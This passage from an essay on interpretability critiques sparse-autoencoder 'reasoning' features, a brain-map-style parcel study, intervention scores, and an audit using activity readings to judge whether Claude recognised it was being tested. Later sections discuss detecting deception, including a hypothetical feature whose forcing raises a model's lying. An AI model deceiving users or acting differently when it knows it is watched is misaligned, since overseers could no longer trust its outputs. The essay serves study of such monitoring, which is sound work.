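This standard is demanding, because even if only one in ten of Gemini's attempts produced a false alarm, it would have an 89% chance of finding three in 50 attempts. Gemini usually needed far fewer attempts. Of the 153 features for which the paper gives the number of rounds, 75% took at most two, so false alarms were easy to find for most of them. The test doesn't measure how often such text occurs naturally, so it can't give a feature's selectivity. A feature could fail the test and still be a useful guide on ordinary text, which rarely includes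 examples like a coffee-machine complaint written in the style of a maths solution.

The two sets of reasoning texts provide further evidence against general reasoning features. A feature for reasoning in general should be among the top features for both sets, but in the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 for maths and the top 100 for general questions shared only 11 to 32. The lists are still related, since two random sets of 100 would share fewer than one.

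The model was also only reading pieces of solutions during these tests. A feature that passed every test would track reasoning in the text, but the model might not be reasoning itself. A model can also work something out without writing down the steps, and tests on these texts would not find a feature for that.

### Why sparsity may favour cue words

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect features for words such as "wait". They represent a model's activity during reasoning as

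h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue word that appears in most reasoning texts. The vector g stands for everything that varies among these texts, such as phrasing and the order of steps, and spreads randomly over many other directions. An SAE with penalty λ subtracts λ/2 from the size of each coefficient and sets any coefficient whose size is below λ/2 to zero.

Suppose a and b are both 1, λ is 0.5, and g spreads over 100 directions. The cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.75. The other coefficients are typically about 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.25, so about 99% of them become zero. The SAE keeps the cue and loses nearly everything else, even though the two parts were originally equally large.

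The calculation assumes that reasoning texts share only the cue. If reasoning had a stable direction of its own, the SAE would keep that direction as easily as it keeps the cue. The argument therefore explains how the experimental results could arise, but doesn't show that models lack a common representation of reasoning. Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many features, or that some features respond to both cue words and reasoning.

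### Steering the "reasoning" features

Finally, the researchers steered Gemma 3 12B, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activity while it generates text. They used three of the top features, each at twice its maximum activation on reasoning texts, and measured accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions:

| Steered feature | AIME | GPQA |
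|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract describes the changes as minimal, which doesn't fit a fall from 37.9% to 13.6%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Scores well below that suggest steering often kept the model from giving a usable answer. Such general disruption isn't evidence for or against the claim that the features represent reasoning.

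### Parcels and capabilities

Another response to the gap between text and process is to give models tasks that call for known abilities and see which features become active. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, did this on a large scale. They modelled their method on brain mapping:

1. They collected 5,683 papers on language models and drew from them a list of 45 capabilities, such as causal reasoning and verification, along with the benchmark datasets that test each one.
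2. They ran Gemma 2 2B and two other models on questions and answers from these datasets, and averaged each SAE feature's activations over each sentence of the answers.
3. They grouped features with similar patterns of activity into "parcels", named after the regions on a brain map. They chose 270 parcels for Gemma 2 2B by combining a statistical measure of clustering with a language model's ratings of the descriptions.
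4. A language model named and described each parcel after reading keywords, the datasets that activated it and up to 50 of its strongest examples.
5. They linked each parcel to capabilities.

Before grouping the features, they removed many that were rarely active and many that were broadly active. To identify the latter, they used what they call a selectivity index:

G = 1 − (average activation)² / (average of squared activation)

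For a feature that is either off or on at a fixed strength, G is 1 minus the share of sentences on which it is active. A feature active on 5% of sentences has a G of 0.95, whatever those sentences are about. The index therefore measures how rarely a feature is active, not which process the activity indicates.

The strength of the link between a parcel and a capability is

link = ½ z(task evidence) + ½ z(similarity of descriptions)

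where z puts both parts on a common scale. The task evidence combines the parcel's activity on the capability's datasets with the effect of steering the parcel on the probability of the correct answer. The other half depends on how similar the wording of the parcel's description is to that of the capability. A parcel could thus have a strong link to "verification" partly because a language model had described its strongest examples in terms of verification.

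Sun and colleagues then tested the links. On held-out examples, strongly linked parcels were more active than unrelated ones by an average of about 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations (paired t-values of 2.75 to 4.02, 46 pairs). When they held a parcel fixed and compared capabilities, the differences were larger, about 0.8 to 1.4 standard deviations. Suppressing linked parcels or capabilities also lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated ones did.

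These are comparisons of averages, as in the first step of the reasoning study. They support the claim that the links contain real information. But the methods set no threshold at which a parcel counts as active, and they don't report how often a parcel is active when its function is absent. They therefore give neither selectivity nor P(function | activity).

Sun and colleagues compared parcel activity during truthful answers and hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the "Country Identification" parcel was more active during hallucinations, by 39.3 units. On NQ-Open, a set of direct factual questions, it was more active during truthful answers, by 39.7 units. Someone would therefore need to know the kind of question to tell whether high activity in this parcel pointed towards a hallucination.

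Their detectors come closer to reverse inference. For each response, a classifier used 12 measures of parcel and capability activity to estimate the probability of failure. For hallucinations, the average AUROC was 0.68 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.84 in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. For failures to refuse harmful requests, it was 0.99 in both models. The classifier weighted failures and successes equally, much like Neurosynth's prior of 0.5, so its probabilities would need adjusting for ordinary use, where failures may be much rarer.

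The wording of the responses may explain much of the near-perfect result for refusals. The detector used activity from the finished response, and a refusal usually contains obvious phrases such as "I can't help with that". The comparison methods used perplexity, output probabilities and sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. Comparing the detector with a classifier that used the response text would have better tested whether the parcels provide information beyond the wording.

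Sun and colleagues also steered individual parcels and found that outputs often moved closer to the parcel's description. But their success rates are probably too high, because they took the highest score from several steering strengths for each example and left out examples whose output did not change. In another experiment, steering several parcels together raised the refusal rate of Gemma 2 2B on harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.6%, though a model that refused every request would score 100% on this test.

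### What interventions add

An intervention can show that a model's output depends on a feature, which no comparison of activity with text can do. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to set out which evidence supports which claim. Their example is refusal:

| Evidence | Question | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does activity in this layer go with refusal? | Researchers can predict refusal from this layer |
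| Intervention | Does changing the activity change refusal? | Changing it here affects refusal on the prompts tested |
| Counterfactual | Would different activity have led to refusal of this particular prompt? | The change would have caused refusal in this one case |

Automated labels and their scores belong in the first row. Joshi and colleagues argue that even if a label predicts a feature's activity on new text, this doesn't establish that the feature represents the concept in the label. Even a successful intervention doesn't show that the researchers have found the mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompts.

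Paulo and colleagues developed a score for labels that describe a feature's effects. The model continues a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the feature's activation changed. A scorer reads each continuation and calculates how probable the label is:

S = average of [log p(label | text with intervention) − log p(label | text without intervention)]

For example, if the intervention raises the label's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, the difference in log probability is ln 10, or about 2.3. A score of zero means the changed text makes the label no more probable than the ordinary text does.

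A strong enough intervention could make the model repeat a single word, which would be easy to label but would reveal little about the feature. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength. They define strength as the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the intervention moves the model's next-token probabilities:

strength = average of Σ p(t) log [p(t) / p′(t)]

Here p(t) is the normal probability of token t, p′(t) is its probability under the intervention, and the sum runs over the vocabulary.

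In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, SAE features had higher intervention scores than features from an SAE with random weights, and their own labels scored higher than randomly assigned ones. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Each feature had two labels, one based on the text that activated it and one based on its effects, so this result suggests that some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them. It doesn't mean that good labels for text are bad labels for effects. The "reputation" feature mentioned earlier, which had a detection score of only 0.6, is one of the features that are easier to describe by their effects.

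A high intervention score still doesn't show selectivity, because the two involve different probabilities. Steering compares

P(behaviour | feature forced on) with P(behaviour | no intervention)

whereas selectivity compares

P(active | process present) with P(active | process absent)

Suppose forcing a feature on raises the share of lies among a model's answers from 1% to 60%. In normal use, the same feature might be active mainly when the model writes dialogue for dishonest characters, and most of the model's lies might occur without it. If it is active in 2% of deceptive responses and 2% of honest ones, its selectivity for deceiving is 1, even though forcing it on greatly increases lying.

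Ma and colleagues describe how a feature that represents only a word could affect a model's reasoning. Steering a feature for the word "wait" makes the model more likely to write "wait". The model has learned that people who write this word often then check their work, so it may do the same. The feature would then cause more checking, although it represents only the word.

Steering can also push a model outside its normal range. Mechanistic Validity says that demonstrations often use five to ten times a feature's typical activation and seldom measure effects beyond the intended behaviour. Setting a feature to zero avoids such extremes and tests whether the model normally relies on it. But Hu and colleagues note that when researchers disable attention heads, later parts of the model can partly compensate, by amounts that vary with the input. A small effect might then mean that other components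 took over.

Hu and colleagues give a similar example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. They therefore distinguish a component's causal relevance (changing it changes the behaviour) from its causal role (the operation it performs). Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, likewise warn that researchers often find a component that affects a behaviour without specifying what it does.

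### Reading a model's state in an audit

Anthropic has used internal activity as evidence about the state of its own models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in two of their results from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), and checked each result differently. Inferring a process in the model from an NLA's description involves the same step as inferring one from a feature's label.

The first interpretation was that Claude knew it was being tested. In each of 10 of the 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had a description that mentioned a test, compared with 4% (2 of 50) for ordinary coding sessions.

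The comparison is weak for any evaluation near the 5% mark, which is only 1.25 times the 4% rate in ordinary sessions. The two ordinary sessions were both about designing evaluations, so the descriptions may have reflected the topic rather than a belief that Claude was being tested. Leaving them out gives 0 of 48, but the true rate could still be as high as 6%. Only evaluations with much higher rates give good reason to think the descriptions distinguish tests from ordinary use. Even then, an evaluation may contain more text about testing than a coding session does, and the descriptions could reflect that text.

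The second case was the rhyming couplet for which Claude seemed to have chosen "rabbit" before writing the line. To test this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made the corresponding change to the model's activity. The final word changed to fit about half the time, which is fairly strong evidence that the activity influenced the choice of rhyme. The test didn't measure how often an NLA mentions a word that the model has no plan to use.

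Neither check can replace the other, because the transcript count did not test whether the supposed awareness affected Claude's behaviour, and the intervention did not measure how often false alarms occurred.

### Hypotheses and conclusions

Feature readings have advantages as a source of hypotheses. Labels take little effort to produce, and a wrong one may waste only the time an auditor spends reading a few transcripts. Researchers also have full access to the model, so they can run the same prompt twice with one word or one activation changed, and attribute the whole difference between the runs to that change. Neuroscientists can't do this with a person's brain because they can't return it to the same state.

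Researchers can record all of a model's activity during an answer and still not know which process was under way, because they have no independent record of, for example, whether the model was deceiving anyone. Testing many features also produces false leads. If researchers compare 16,384 features between honest and deceptive transcripts, about 160 will differ at the 1% significance level by chance. If one of these has a label such as "deception", researchers can mistake it for a discovery.

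Hu and colleagues propose a set of distinctions for moving from such leads to conclusions about mechanisms. The most relevant one, mentioned earlier, is between information that is present and information that the model uses. They cite a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. To test a "deception" feature in the same way, researchers would check whether its activity predicts misleading answers when the topic is held constant, and whether removing the feature makes those answers more honest.

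They also recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. SAEs trained separately on the same model can learn different features while the broader subspaces they cover stay much the same. A process may therefore have a stable representation that no single feature captures. This is a reasonable defence against the results for reasoning, since Ma and colleagues tested features one at a time, but it doesn't help someone draw a conclusion from one active feature on a catalog page.

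Researchers can get some of the missing evidence by varying the topic and the process separately. They could ask a model questions that it reliably answers correctly, some about fraud and some about geography, and tell it to answer half of each group falsely. A feature that tracks the topic of fraud would be more active on the fraud questions, while one that tracks false answering would be more active on the false answers in both groups.

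The instruction to answer falsely is itself text about deception, so the experiment needs a control. The prompt could address the same instruction to a character in a story while the model answers truthfully. If the feature is equally active in both cases, it is probably responding to the instruction. If it is active only when the model gives a false answer, the evidence for the third reading is much stronger. The result would still apply only to lies told on request, and a model that misleads a user without being asked may rely on different features.
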